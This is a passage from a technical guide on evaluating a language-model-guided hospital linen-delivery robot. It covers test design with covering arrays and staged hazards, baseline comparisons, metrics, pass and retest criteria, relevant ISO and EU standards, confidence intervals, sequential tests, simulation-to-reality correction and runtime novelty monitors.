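Developers can reword the prompt on the spot when a run fails, but the corridor where it failed then becomes a development site, and they need a new one for the final result. Tuning can change the success rate substantially. In the 2026 BARN finals, one of the 12 attempts before tuning succeeded, compared with 16 of the 60 after it.

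### Step 3: test factors singly, then together

Single-factor tests show what causes a failure. The robot first makes a baseline run with every factor at its easiest level, the first in the table. The team then changes one factor at a time. With six factors and two harder levels for each, this takes 12 more runs, or 13 in total. The route should stay the same so that each run can be compared with the baseline, as in the simulated comparisons by Jiang and colleagues.

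The benchmark by Jiang and colleagues can help a team choose test levels for light, depth readings and wording. They included vibration and wheel slip only through their effect on the camera image and left the effect on the robot's movement to future work, so the team has to base its levels for the floor on the building itself.

Some failures appear only when two conditions occur together. The robot may cope with a damp floor and with a slow network, but slide past a turn when it has both. Testing every combination of six factors at three levels would take

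$$3^6 = 729$$

runs per corridor. At ten minutes each, including the time to move the furniture, that is more than 120 hours.

Software testers often deal with this by covering pairs. Two factors with three levels each have nine possible pairs of levels, and six factors form 15 such couples, so there are 135 pairs to cover. One run covers 15 of them at once. A set of runs that includes every pair at least once is called a covering array, and for this example 12 runs are enough:

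| Run | Obstacles | People | Light | Floor | Instruction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | None | Night | Dry | Route | 0.5 s |
| 2 | Clear | Two | Day | Dry | Room | 0.1 s |
| 3 | One side | None | Day | Mat | Route | 0.1 s |
| 4 | One side | Two | Low sun | Damp | Room | 0.5 s |
| 5 | One side | Six | Night | Mat | Room | 2 s |
| 6 | Both sides | Two | Night | Mat | Casual | 0.5 s |
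| 7 | Both sides | Six | Day | Damp | Route | 2 s |
| 8 | Both sides | None | Low sun | Dry | Casual | 2 s |
| 9 | Clear | Six | Low sun | Damp | Casual | 0.1 s |
| 10 | Clear | Two | Low sun | Mat | Route | 2 s |
| 11 | One side | Six | Day | Dry | Casual | 0.5 s |
| 12 | Both sides | None | Night | Damp | Room | 0.1 s |

A reader can check any pair of conditions. For example, night lighting and a damp floor occur together in run 12, and six people and a two-second delay occur together in runs 5 and 7. Nine runs would be enough to cover every pair for up to four factors at three levels each, but not for six factors.

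Each level appears in four of the 12 runs. If the robot can't drive on a damp floor at all, a third of the runs will fail for that reason, and the team will learn little else from them. The single-factor runs therefore come first, and the team should fix any such fault, or remove the level from the operating domain, before starting the combinations.

In runs 7 and 9, people move about on a damp floor, and one of them hurries. The team shouldn't ask volunteers to do that, but can use foam dummies on small remote-controlled platforms instead.

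Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three or more conditions combine. Six factors at three levels have 540 three-way combinations, and the 12 runs include 240 of them. One missing combination is beds and trolleys on both sides, six people and night lighting. A ward looks roughly like this during an emergency at night, so the hospital would have good reason to add it as a thirteenth run. Covering all 540 combinations would take at least 27 runs, because any three factors have 27 combinations of levels and each run tests only one of them.

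This method has two further problems when used for robots. A robot might fail in only one run out of five under the same conditions, whereas software testers can often assume that a faulty combination fails every time. A single run would probably miss the robot's fault, so the team has to repeat the array. A run can also end too early. If the robot gets stuck between the beds at the start of run 8, it never reaches the sunlit stretch at the end of the corridor, so the run doesn't test low sun. The team should mark that run's pairs involving low sun as untested and repeat the run once it has dealt with the first fault.

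### Step 4: add hard cases

The array varies ordinary conditions, so sudden events need their own tests, each with a required response that the team writes down in advance. Porters are a good source of events to test, since they push beds along these corridors every day and know where near-collisions happen.

| Case | How to stage it | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Person steps out | An assistant pulls a foam dummy from a side door at 1.4 m/s, 1.5 m ahead of the robot | The robot stands still before any contact |
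| Blocked route | Staff park a bed across the corridor after the robot has set off | It takes another route or asks for help within a minute |
| Glass door | The robot approaches a closed glass door head-on, then at 45° | No contact |
| False landmark | A second linen trolley stands near the one in the instruction, or an old ward sign is still up | It reaches the right door or asks |
| Lost connection | A technician switches off the nearest Wi-Fi access point for 30 s | It stops clear of doorways and, once reconnected, ignores any command based on old pictures |
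| Absent recipient | The nurse in the request has moved to another room | It asks or reports back, and keeps the supplies |
| Open stairs | The route passes the top of a staircase, with the robot on a tether | It stays behind a marked line |

The team also has to check that a case is physically possible to pass. A robot that reacts within 0.1 s needs a gap of about 1.0 m, as in the earlier calculation, so a start at 1.5 m is demanding but fair. At 0.8 m, braking alone can't prevent contact. A run at that distance is still useful because it shows how much the robot slows down. With the same reaction time and braking, it should be moving at about 0.15 m/s when the dummy touches it.

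Developers can simulate a glass door by deleting a patch of the depth image, as Jiang and colleagues did, but a real pane may also reflect the corridor behind the robot.

### Step 5: find out what the language model contributes

A success rate for the whole robot doesn't show how good the language model is. The team can find that out by repeating the same deliveries with the model replaced. It should alternate the versions over the day so that both run in quiet and busy hours.

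Suppose the robot makes 60 deliveries in each version, 20 for each style of instruction, with these invented results:

| What chooses the waypoints | Route | Room | Casual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16 | 15 | 11 | 42 of 60 |
| Conventional planner, with the destination typed in | 19 | 19 | 19 | 57 of 60 |
| Program that looks for a room name in the request | 14 | 19 | 3 | 36 of 60 |
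| Random choice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 of 60 |

The planner's 57 deliveries show that the robot can drive these routes, so most of the language model's 18 failures come from its choice of waypoints. The model does far better than chance, but it does worse than a simple name search when the request contains a room name, and it has a large advantage only on casual requests. On these numbers, the hospital might use the name search for requests that contain a room name and pass the rest to the language model.

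A person who picks the waypoints from the same pictures and map would be another useful comparison, as in Butter-Bench.

The team should also run the same routes in simulation with the safety layer on and off. If collisions rise from 1% of runs to 3% without the layer, the model's commands are mostly safe in those scenes. If they rise to 40%, nearly all the safety comes from the layer, and hazards its sensors can't detect are far more serious, so the team should run many more tests with the glass door and the stairs.

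### Step 6: record more than success

Two robots can both complete 90% of their deliveries although a porter had to free one of them in every second run. The team therefore needs definitions that two observers would apply in the same way. For the example, these would do:

- A near miss is any moment when the robot is moving and would reach a person within one second if neither changed speed. At a closing speed of 1.9 m/s, that means a gap of less than 1.9 m in the direction of travel.
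- An intervention is anything a person does to help, including pressing the stop button, moving a trolley out of the way and repeating a request in other words. A delivery with an intervention doesn't count as a success.
- A safety-layer activation is a command that the layer changed or blocked. The log should give the share of all commands and the reason for each activation.
- Stuck time is any period of more than 20 seconds in which the robot moves less than 20 cm, unless it is waiting for someone to unload it.

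The team should also record every contact, however light. Ceiling cameras help because an observer walking beside the robot changes how people behave around it. The log should include each picture, command and delay so that the team can tell whether a late reply or a wrong one caused a failure.

Improving one of these counts can worsen another. A large safety margin reduces near misses but increases the time the robot spends stuck, and a robot that calls for help early has fewer collisions but more interventions. The hospital should decide which counts matter most to it before it has the results.

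### Step 7: fix the pass criteria and the rules for retesting

Criteria set after a test tend to fit what the robot did, so in the example the developer and the hospital sign the criteria beforehand. The robot fails the whole test if it makes any moving contact with a person or puts a wheel over the line at the stairs, whatever its success rate. The only exception is the 0.8 m dummy runs, which have a limit on contact speed instead. The other criteria are minimum success rates and limits on interventions and stuck time. The number of runs needed to support a given minimum is a separate statistical question.

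The minimum success rate should apply to each level of each factor as well as to the average. A third of the runs in the array use night lighting, so if the robot succeeds in 90% of all runs but every failure happens at night, its success rate at night is only 70%.

The signed document also lists which later changes make the result out of date:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Different language model, new version of the same model, or further training | Everything, in corridors the developers haven't used |
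| New prompt wording, temperature or format for sensor readings | Everything, in corridors the developers haven't used |
| Different camera or laser scanner, or a new position for either | Everything |
| New planner or safety-layer settings | Runs with obstacles or people, all hard cases and the simulated run without the safety layer |
| Heavier load, or new wheels or brakes | Floor levels, the dummy test and the stairs |
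| New server or network | Delay levels and the lost connection |
| Ward outside the operating domain | New levels for the factors that differ, singly and in a new array |

A reworded prompt warrants a full retest because a developer can't tell from reading it whether it will make planning fail, as some wordings did for Hafez and colleagues. Running the new wording through the simulated tests first takes little effort and will catch the worst cases.

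### What published test methods supply

The closest standard to this procedure is part 2, on navigation, of *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It describes how to measure the accuracy and repeatability of the robot's final position and heading, its detection and avoidance of obstacles, its deviation from a path, its passage through narrow gaps and the accuracy of its map. The second edition, from January 2024, added the last three.

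A team can adopt several good practices from the standard. It separates a test configuration, which is one arrangement of objects, from a trial, which is a single run in that arrangement. It makes the robot's rated load and speed the default test conditions. It also requires the report to state the light, temperature and humidity, and the position of any landmarks the team installed to help the robot.

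ISO's standard test conditions are milder than those of a hospital at night. They specify lighting of 100 to 1,000 lux and a hard, level floor with a coefficient of friction between 0.6 and 1.0. A dim corridor or a damp floor may well fall outside those ranges, although a manufacturer can declare other environmental conditions. The standard conditions omit reflectivity, which makes glass doors and polished floors difficult for robots and which, according to a note in the standard, can affect performance.

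The test paths are also short. Their length depends on the robot's width $w$ in millimetres, through a unit

$$L_U = \left\lceil \frac{w}{500} \right\rceil \times 500\ \text{mm},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The tests of position accuracy use a distance of $5L_U$, which is 2.5 m for a robot 50 cm wide. That is enough to measure how precisely the robot stops, but errors that build up over a 60 m corridor would hardly appear. Manufacturers may specify a longer distance. None of the listed measures involves a spoken or written request, so the standard can test the planner in the example but not the language model.

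ASTM F3244, a test method from the standards body ASTM International, covers navigation through a defined area with little room on either side of the vehicle. Different sites can reproduce its generic floor shapes, so it is a good source for the narrow-gap levels. It doesn't test the choice of destination either.

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists eight principles for robots that move among people, including safety, comfort, politeness and legibility, which means that people can tell what the robot is about to do. It also gives advice on scenarios, measurements and simulators, but the hospital still has to set its own pass marks. Following these guidelines, the hospital would ask nurses whether the robot made them step aside or feel uneasy, because a count of contacts would miss this.

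### Safety standards and European law

ISO says its navigation standard isn't suitable for verifying or validating safety. The safety standard for this kind of robot is ISO 13482, which was being revised in 2026. In June, ISO still listed the 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, as current. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. A webinar page from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to a 2026 edition, so a buyer should check ISO's catalogue before naming an edition in a contract.

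The 2014 edition concentrates on personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. The new edition covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but isn't intended for medical applications. The linen robot in the example probably doesn't count as a medical application, though the developer should confirm this, especially if the robot will also carry medicines.

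ISO 13482 doesn't supply a collision test. In the 2014 edition, ISO warned that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognized limits for pain or injury. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed update addresses hazards, risk assessment and scenarios of use, but sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. In the article, Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticizes the update for these omissions.

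American factories can draw on a newer standard that covers the user's responsibilities in daily operation (Automation World, *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series*, 2026). It applies to industrial sites, but a hospital could borrow from it when assigning duties such as staff training.

In Europe, the robot would also have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. The trade magazine Mondo Macchina says the regulation adds requirements on protection against alteration, which concerns cybersecurity, and on a supervisory function.

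A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess. Two of them cover "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", either in a safety component or in a system embedded in the machine. A system must meet both conditions, self-evolving behaviour and a safety function. In the example, the safety layer uses fixed calculations and the language model only picks waypoints, so on a plain reading neither belongs in these categories. If the developer relied on the language model to recognize stairs or people, the model would perform a safety function and could then belong in them. The phrase doesn't settle whether a model that stopped learning before delivery counts as self-evolving, so a manufacturer should get legal advice on that.

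The EU's rules for AI in machinery changed again in July 2026. A new regulation moves the main technical requirements for high-risk systems from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organization that follows occupational risks in Europe. The European Commission has to write these requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use harmonized standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they comply, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The details of what a developer must test may therefore still change.

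The Machinery Regulation also affects retesting because, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. A hospital that replaces the language model on its own initiative could take on that duty from the manufacturer, which is another reason to put the retest table in the contract.

### Cases that no list contains

A critic could object that this planning tests only what the planners thought of. An array can cover every pair of listed factors and still leave out an important factor that nobody listed. A list could easily miss a hazard like the carpet that tripped Fauna Robotics' robot.

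The objection is correct, and it is the best argument for reserved sites. A real corridor contains things that nobody put on the list, such as a mirror at a junction, a floor polisher with a trailing cable or a patient who talks to the robot. The robot can meet these in a reserved corridor even if the developers didn't foresee them. If it fails for an unlisted reason in two of three reserved corridors, the list is clearly inadequate. Each such failure should become a new factor or hard case, and the developers then need a fresh corridor to test whether the longer list is better.

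However, three corridors can't represent every hospital. They may all be in one country, use the same style of sign and be tested in the same season. Hospitals that volunteer for a test may also be tidier and better staffed than those that don't.

A staged release extends the test into normal use while limiting the harm. The robot in the example might start in one corridor at half speed, with an attendant beside it. It could then work at full speed with the attendant, later alone at quiet times, and finally alone at all hours. Each stage needs its own criteria for moving on and for going back. This exposes the robot to far more situations than a week of testing, including shift changes, deliveries and activity at night.

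The attendant also makes the early stages easier, because people give way to a robot with a staff member beside it and children are less likely to climb on it. Operating without an attendant is a new condition, so the robot should go back to half speed for the first weeks.

Neither method can rule out rare events. A hazard that arises once in a thousand deliveries will probably not appear in 200 test runs, and a staged release may reveal it only when someone gets hurt. Robots that run the same model can also share its faults, so a hospital that buys twenty of them can't assume they will fail independently.

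## How many trials are needed and what simulation can replace

The linen robot in the invented hospital example completed 46 of 50 deliveries in the laboratory, or 92%. Its true success rate, the share it would complete over a large number of such deliveries, could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. If the contract requires a rate of at least 90%, those 50 runs can't show that the robot meets the requirement, even in the laboratory.

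Samples of this size are normal in robotics. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give 10 to 60 trials per condition as typical, because someone has to reset the scene after each one. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands reported the number of trials behind a success rate.

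### Error bars on a success rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For $k$ successes in $n$ runs, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z \sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. After ten failures in ten runs it runs from 0% to 0%, which would imply that the robot can never succeed, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, lists the Wilson interval for every possible result from ten trials. Eight successes give 49% to 94%, and even ten give only 72% to 100%.

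In the ten-scene test by Wang and colleagues, JanusVLN succeeded in 22 of 100 runs, which gives an interval of 15% to 31% for its true success rate. CLASH succeeded in 51, which gives 41% to 61%. CLASH's seven collisions are compatible with a true collision rate of 3% to 14%. Halving the width of any of these intervals takes about four times as many runs.

A buyer who requires a minimum success rate needs only a lower bound on the robot's rate. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) calculated such bounds in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* for a robot arm that poured ice into a sink. The arm succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, or 76%, which supports a claim of at least 64.1% with 95% confidence. That would satisfy a requirement of 60% but not one of 70%.

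To show a success rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, a robot needs 29 runs without a failure, 46 with one failure or 61 with two. The team has to choose one of these tests in advance, because switching to a longer one after a failure gives the robot a second chance to pass by luck. Short tests also reject good robots. A robot with a true success rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing the 29-run test and a 41% chance of passing the 61-run test. A test of around 200 runs raises its chance to about 80%.

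### Runs without a collision

If a robot has probability $p$ of a collision in each run, it completes $n$ independent runs without one with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After a hundred runs without a collision, the true collision rate could therefore be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 collision-free runs, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. If one collision occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the team needs about 4,700 runs.

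Even a collision rate of 0.1% per delivery may be too high. At that rate, 20 robots that each make 20 deliveries a day would have a collision every two or three days.

Staging events can considerably reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose that, according to the hospital's records, someone steps out in front of a trolley in one delivery out of a hundred. If the robot stops in time in all 100 tests with a dummy, the chance of contact per event is at most about 3%, and the chance per delivery is at most 0.03%. It would take about 10,000 ordinary deliveries without contact to support the same figure. The calculation covers only this cause of collisions, and it assumes that the dummy moves as people do and that the estimate of how often people step out is accurate.

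### Why runs at one site overlap

All of these formulas assume that runs are independent and that conditions stay the same between them. Vincent and colleagues give two examples of breaking this assumption: continuing until enough runs have succeeded, and testing while the light changes at sunset. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation can also link trials. If a delivery robot keeps its map from one errand to the next, one wrongly mapped trolley can affect every later errand that afternoon.

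Runs in the same building are also correlated. An undetected glass door can cause the same failure in run after run, and the tenth failure teaches the team little beyond what it learned from the first.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two runs at the same site. It is 0 if the site makes no difference and 1 if every run at a site ends the same way. With $k$ sites, $m$ runs at each and an overall success rate $p$, the variance of the measured rate is

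$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{km}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The fraction is the variance for independent runs. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, accounts for the variation each run shares with the $m-1$ others at its site. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

With ten runs per site and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, so 100 runs give about as much information as 36 independent runs. The intervals for the ten-scene test then widen to 12–38% for JanusVLN's success, 35–66% for CLASH's success and 2–20% for CLASH's collisions. A hundred runs without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate as high as about 8%, instead of 3%.

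The assumed $\rho$ of 0.2 is plausible for places as different as a library and a garden. At a success rate near 50%, it means that the rates at individual sites typically differ from the average by about 22 percentage points. CLASH's collisions suggest a higher value. All seven happened in two of the ten scenes, and however they were divided between those two, the standard estimate of $\rho$ is at least 0.26. But an estimate from ten sites is very rough, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, warns that statistical corrections for linked results can be unreliable when there are few groups.

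### New sites or more repeats

The same 100 runs are worth very different amounts depending on how a team spreads them. With $\rho = 0.2$:

| Sites | Runs at each site | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 5 | 56 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

Testing at $k$ sites gives no more evidence than $k/\rho$ independent runs would, however many runs a team makes. Even after a year of testing, the hospital's three reserved corridors therefore give no more evidence about corridors elsewhere than 15 independent runs would.

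New sites also take time to arrange. If preparing a site takes as long as $c$ runs, the most efficient number of runs per site is

$$m = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} .$$

If preparing a site takes four hours and each run takes ten minutes, $c = 24$, so with $\rho = 0.2$ the best number of runs is about ten per site. If preparation takes only one hour, the best number drops to about five.

These calculations apply to a developer making claims about buildings in general. A hospital that will use the robot only in the three corridors it tested doesn't have to generalize to others, so it needs more runs in those corridors. It should spread them over different days and shifts, because runs on one afternoon are correlated, just as runs in one building are.

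Repeats under identical conditions are also necessary because a language model may choose a different waypoint when it receives the same prompt twice. Small changes in the camera image can also alter its choice, even at a low temperature. Wang and colleagues ran each instruction once per system with a fixed random seed, so their data can't distinguish tasks a system always fails from tasks it fails occasionally. If the robot fails one time in five in some condition, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while 14 runs have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. Running 14 trials is impractical for every combination in a test plan but feasible for the few most dangerous ones.

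### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

When two systems attempt the same tasks, McNemar's test compares them using only the tasks that one completes and the other fails, because the rest don't help to separate them. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the first system completes and $c$ the number that only the second completes. If the systems are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to fall in either group, so $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. Pairing also removes much of the effect of the site, because both systems face the same hard corridors.

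JanusVLN completed two return trips in the ten-scene test and CLASH completed none, so their results differed on only two of the ten tasks. If the systems were equally good at returning, the same one would come out ahead on both of those tasks half the time by chance, so this difference is no evidence that either is better.

The overall difference of 29 tasks is much stronger evidence. One system succeeded where the other failed on between 33 and 73 tasks, depending on how much their successes overlapped. At 73, the least favourable case, the 95% interval for CLASH's advantage runs from about 13 to 45 percentage points. Applying the design effect of 2.8 widens this to about 3 to 55 points, which still excludes zero. The lead over JanusVLN is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its size is very uncertain.

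The number of tasks a comparison needs depends on how often the systems disagree. For a true difference $\delta$ and a share $\psi$ of tasks on which only one of them succeeds, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

tasks. For a difference of 20 percentage points, that is 57 tasks if the systems disagree on 30% of them and 96 if they disagree on half.

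### Stopping a comparison early

If a team adds ten more runs after a promising but inconclusive result and tests again, a false positive becomes more likely, because each test is another chance for luck to produce a "significant" difference. When a team tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs, the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good systems rises to about 14%.

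Sequential tests are designed to let evaluators check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. In one such test, STEP, developed by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, the evaluators set an error limit and a maximum number of runs in advance. STEP divides the permitted error over all possible stopping points. Before the test begins, software calculates whether to declare one system better or continue for every possible pair of success counts. The evaluators then look up the answer after each pair of runs.

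In tests on robot arms, one version of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of runs and another in 92%. STEP needed 19 to 23 runs of each to tell them apart, depending on the maximum number of runs chosen. In another experiment, a single policy succeeded in 80% of runs with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and STEP needed 8 to 13 runs in each condition to detect the difference. A hospital could use the same method to test whether a robot does worse in its corridors than in the laboratory. However, STEP could not separate closer success rates of 68% and 76% after 100 runs each.

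Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to partial credit, such as the share of a task completed. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a bet. The team starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each pair of runs:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl[1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr].$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and old systems' scores, from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ is the share of the stake to bet, which the software sets using only earlier runs. If the new system is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and declare the new system better as soon as the stake reaches 20. In tests on existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer runs than methods with a fixed sample size.

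Partial credit is useful for choosing between two prompts during development. It is less suitable for a pass mark, because a robot that carries linen 90% of the way hasn't delivered it. *AnyRank* (2026) applies sequential testing to rankings of several systems.

These tests don't solve the problem of linked runs, as *HolidayFactory* notes. If all the runs before an early stop took place in the first corridor, the result applies only to that corridor. It helps to mix the sites in random order and to require a minimum number of sites before stopping.

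### Does success in simulation predict success on a robot?

The classic test of this in navigation predates language-model systems. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a 6.5 m by 10 m laboratory room in three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Nine networks trained to drive to a given position then attempted the same routes in the real room and in simulation. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

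Kadian and colleagues measured the correlation between the nine simulated success rates and the nine real ones. A value of 1 means the two rise together along a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. With the settings of a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation was only 0.18. Nearly all the networks succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

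One cause was that the simulator let robots slide along walls. The networks had learned to take shortcuts by pressing against obstacles, but the real robot stopped when it touched one. With sliding turned off and no simulated motor noise, the correlation rose to 0.844. R2R-CE also allows sliding, so its rankings may be misleading for the same reason.

The higher correlation is based on only nine networks, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. The team also chose the simulator settings that best matched these nine results, which makes the match look better than it would be for new networks or rooms. Even with those settings, the simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of networks in the wrong order by SPL.

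Newer evidence for language-guided navigation is encouraging but sparse. *VLAN* (2026), a benchmark for accessible navigation, compared seven general vision-language models on 30 real trajectories and found that they ranked in largely the same order as in simulation. The paper calls this result preliminary, and 30 trajectories are too few to separate the top two models, which scored 30.2% and 28.3%.

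*HumanoidVLN* includes a pilot in which DualVLN steered a Unitree G1 humanoid through 20 episodes, each also run in simulation. The final distances from the goal in the real and simulated runs had a correlation of 0.935 and differed by 0.68 m on average. This is good evidence that the episodes that were hard for DualVLN in simulation were also hard for it on the real robot, but it doesn't show whether simulation would rank DualVLN correctly against other models.

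Simulation may not rank models in the same order as real trials. With a simulated G1 in HumanoidVLN, JanusVLN succeeded in 44.6% of episodes and StreamVLN in 26.8%. In StereoNav's tests on a real G1, StreamVLN succeeded almost twice as often as JanusVLN. The two comparisons used different places, instructions and stopping distances, and with only 60 real runs per model, chance could have affected the result. Still, a buyer who relied on the simulation results might have chosen the model that performs worse on a real robot.

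How well simulation predicts the real performance of robot arms varies with the task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated scores and 752 real attempts at picking up objects, with more uncertainty for opening and closing things. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58, with the largest gap between simulation and reality on tasks that needed precise alignment. If the same holds for navigation, a simulator will predict success in a wide corridor better than in a narrow doorway. The BARN team that did well in simulation but completed none of the physical courses fits that pattern.

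A high correlation also doesn't make the simulated success rate correct. If three systems score 80%, 70% and 60% in simulation and 40%, 35% and 30% in reality, the correlation is perfect, but every real score is half the simulated one.

### Correcting a simulated success rate with real runs

If the simulator is consistently too optimistic, a small number of real runs can measure by how much. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim for doing this. The team simulates many tasks, picks some at random and repeats those on the real robot. In its simplest form, with separate sets of $N$ simulated and $n$ paired tasks, the estimate is

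$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}} .$$

Here $f$ is the simulated result of a task and $Y$ the real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

In an invented example, a delivery robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated deliveries. On 50 other deliveries that the team both simulates and runs for real, it succeeds 41 times in simulation and 31 times in reality. The correction is $(31 - 41)/50 = -20$ percentage points, so the estimate is 60%. Whether this is more precise than the 62% from the real runs alone depends on how the successes match up. Two simulators could both produce these totals:

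| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 31 | 26 |
| Success only in simulation | 10 | 15 |
| Success only in reality | 0 | 5 |
| Failure in both | 9 | 4 |
| Variance of real minus simulated result | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Rough 95% margin of error | ±11 points | ±17 points |
| Equivalent number of real runs | 70 | 32 |

The 50 real runs alone have a variance of $0.62 \times 0.38 = 0.24$ and a margin of about ±13 points. Simulator A therefore saves the team 20 real runs, while simulator B makes the estimate worse than ignoring the simulation. The method can save real trials only if

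$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - f) < \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

When simulated and real results vary equally, this requires their task-by-task correlation to be above 0.5. More simulation can't make up for a poor match. Even a million simulated deliveries would raise simulator A's equivalent runs only from 70 to 74, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the 50 real deliveries.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% for one policy, where the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and by over 20% for another, where it was 0.59. When the researchers left out one difficult starting position for the second policy, the correlation fell to about zero and the reduction disappeared. The simulated results distinguished the difficult position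 from the easy ones but didn't predict smaller differences.

For navigation, the simulated tasks have to represent the places where the robot will work, so a hospital would need simulated copies of its own corridors. Scanning them may be practical, since Kadian and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to reconstruct each arrangement of their room. But a static scan contains no porters or moving beds, so the results of the paired runs would probably match less closely at busy times.

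Saving a quarter of the real runs is useful, but most of them are still needed. Simulation can replace far more physical testing earlier, when developers are looking for faults, discarding bad prompts and running the robot with its safety layer off.

### Places unlike those in the sample

A confidence interval describes only the population from which the runs were sampled. Vincent and colleagues state that their bounds hold only for the environment they tested. Their ice-pouring robot succeeded in 38 of 50 runs at a table where the cup it had to pick up was the only red object, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With another red object in view, the same policy succeeded in four of 50 runs, far below that bound.

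A thousand runs on the first table would have narrowed the interval around 76% but wouldn't have included a single case of the problem. *Physical AI* likewise notes that such statistical bounds don't establish robustness to distribution shift.

The possible effect on a real building is easy to calculate. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$ under tested conditions and a share $q$ of its deliveries takes place under other conditions, its overall success rate can be anywhere between

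$$(1-q)\,p \quad\text{and}\quad (1-q)\,p + q .$$

With $p = 90\%$ and $q = 20\%$, the range is 72% to 92%. Statistical analysis can't narrow it without data from the untested conditions, and $q$ changes whenever the hospital rearranges a ward or starts sending the robot somewhere new.

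## Noticing unfamiliar conditions while the robot runs

A hospital can't list in advance every way its wards will change, so the robot needs to detect during a delivery when conditions differ from those it was tested in. A program called a runtime monitor does this by computing a score from the robot's pictures, commands or movements many times per run and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The robot also needs a suitable response to the alarm, because the alarm alone won't complete the delivery or move the robot out of a doorway.

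### Unfamiliar pictures

The simplest monitor compares the current picture with pictures stored from successful runs. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar scenes get embeddings that point in similar directions. For a current embedding $e_t$ and stored embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_N$, one possible score is

$$s_t = -\max_{i}\; \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}.$$

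It is −1 if the robot has stored an identical picture, and it rises as the best match gets worse.

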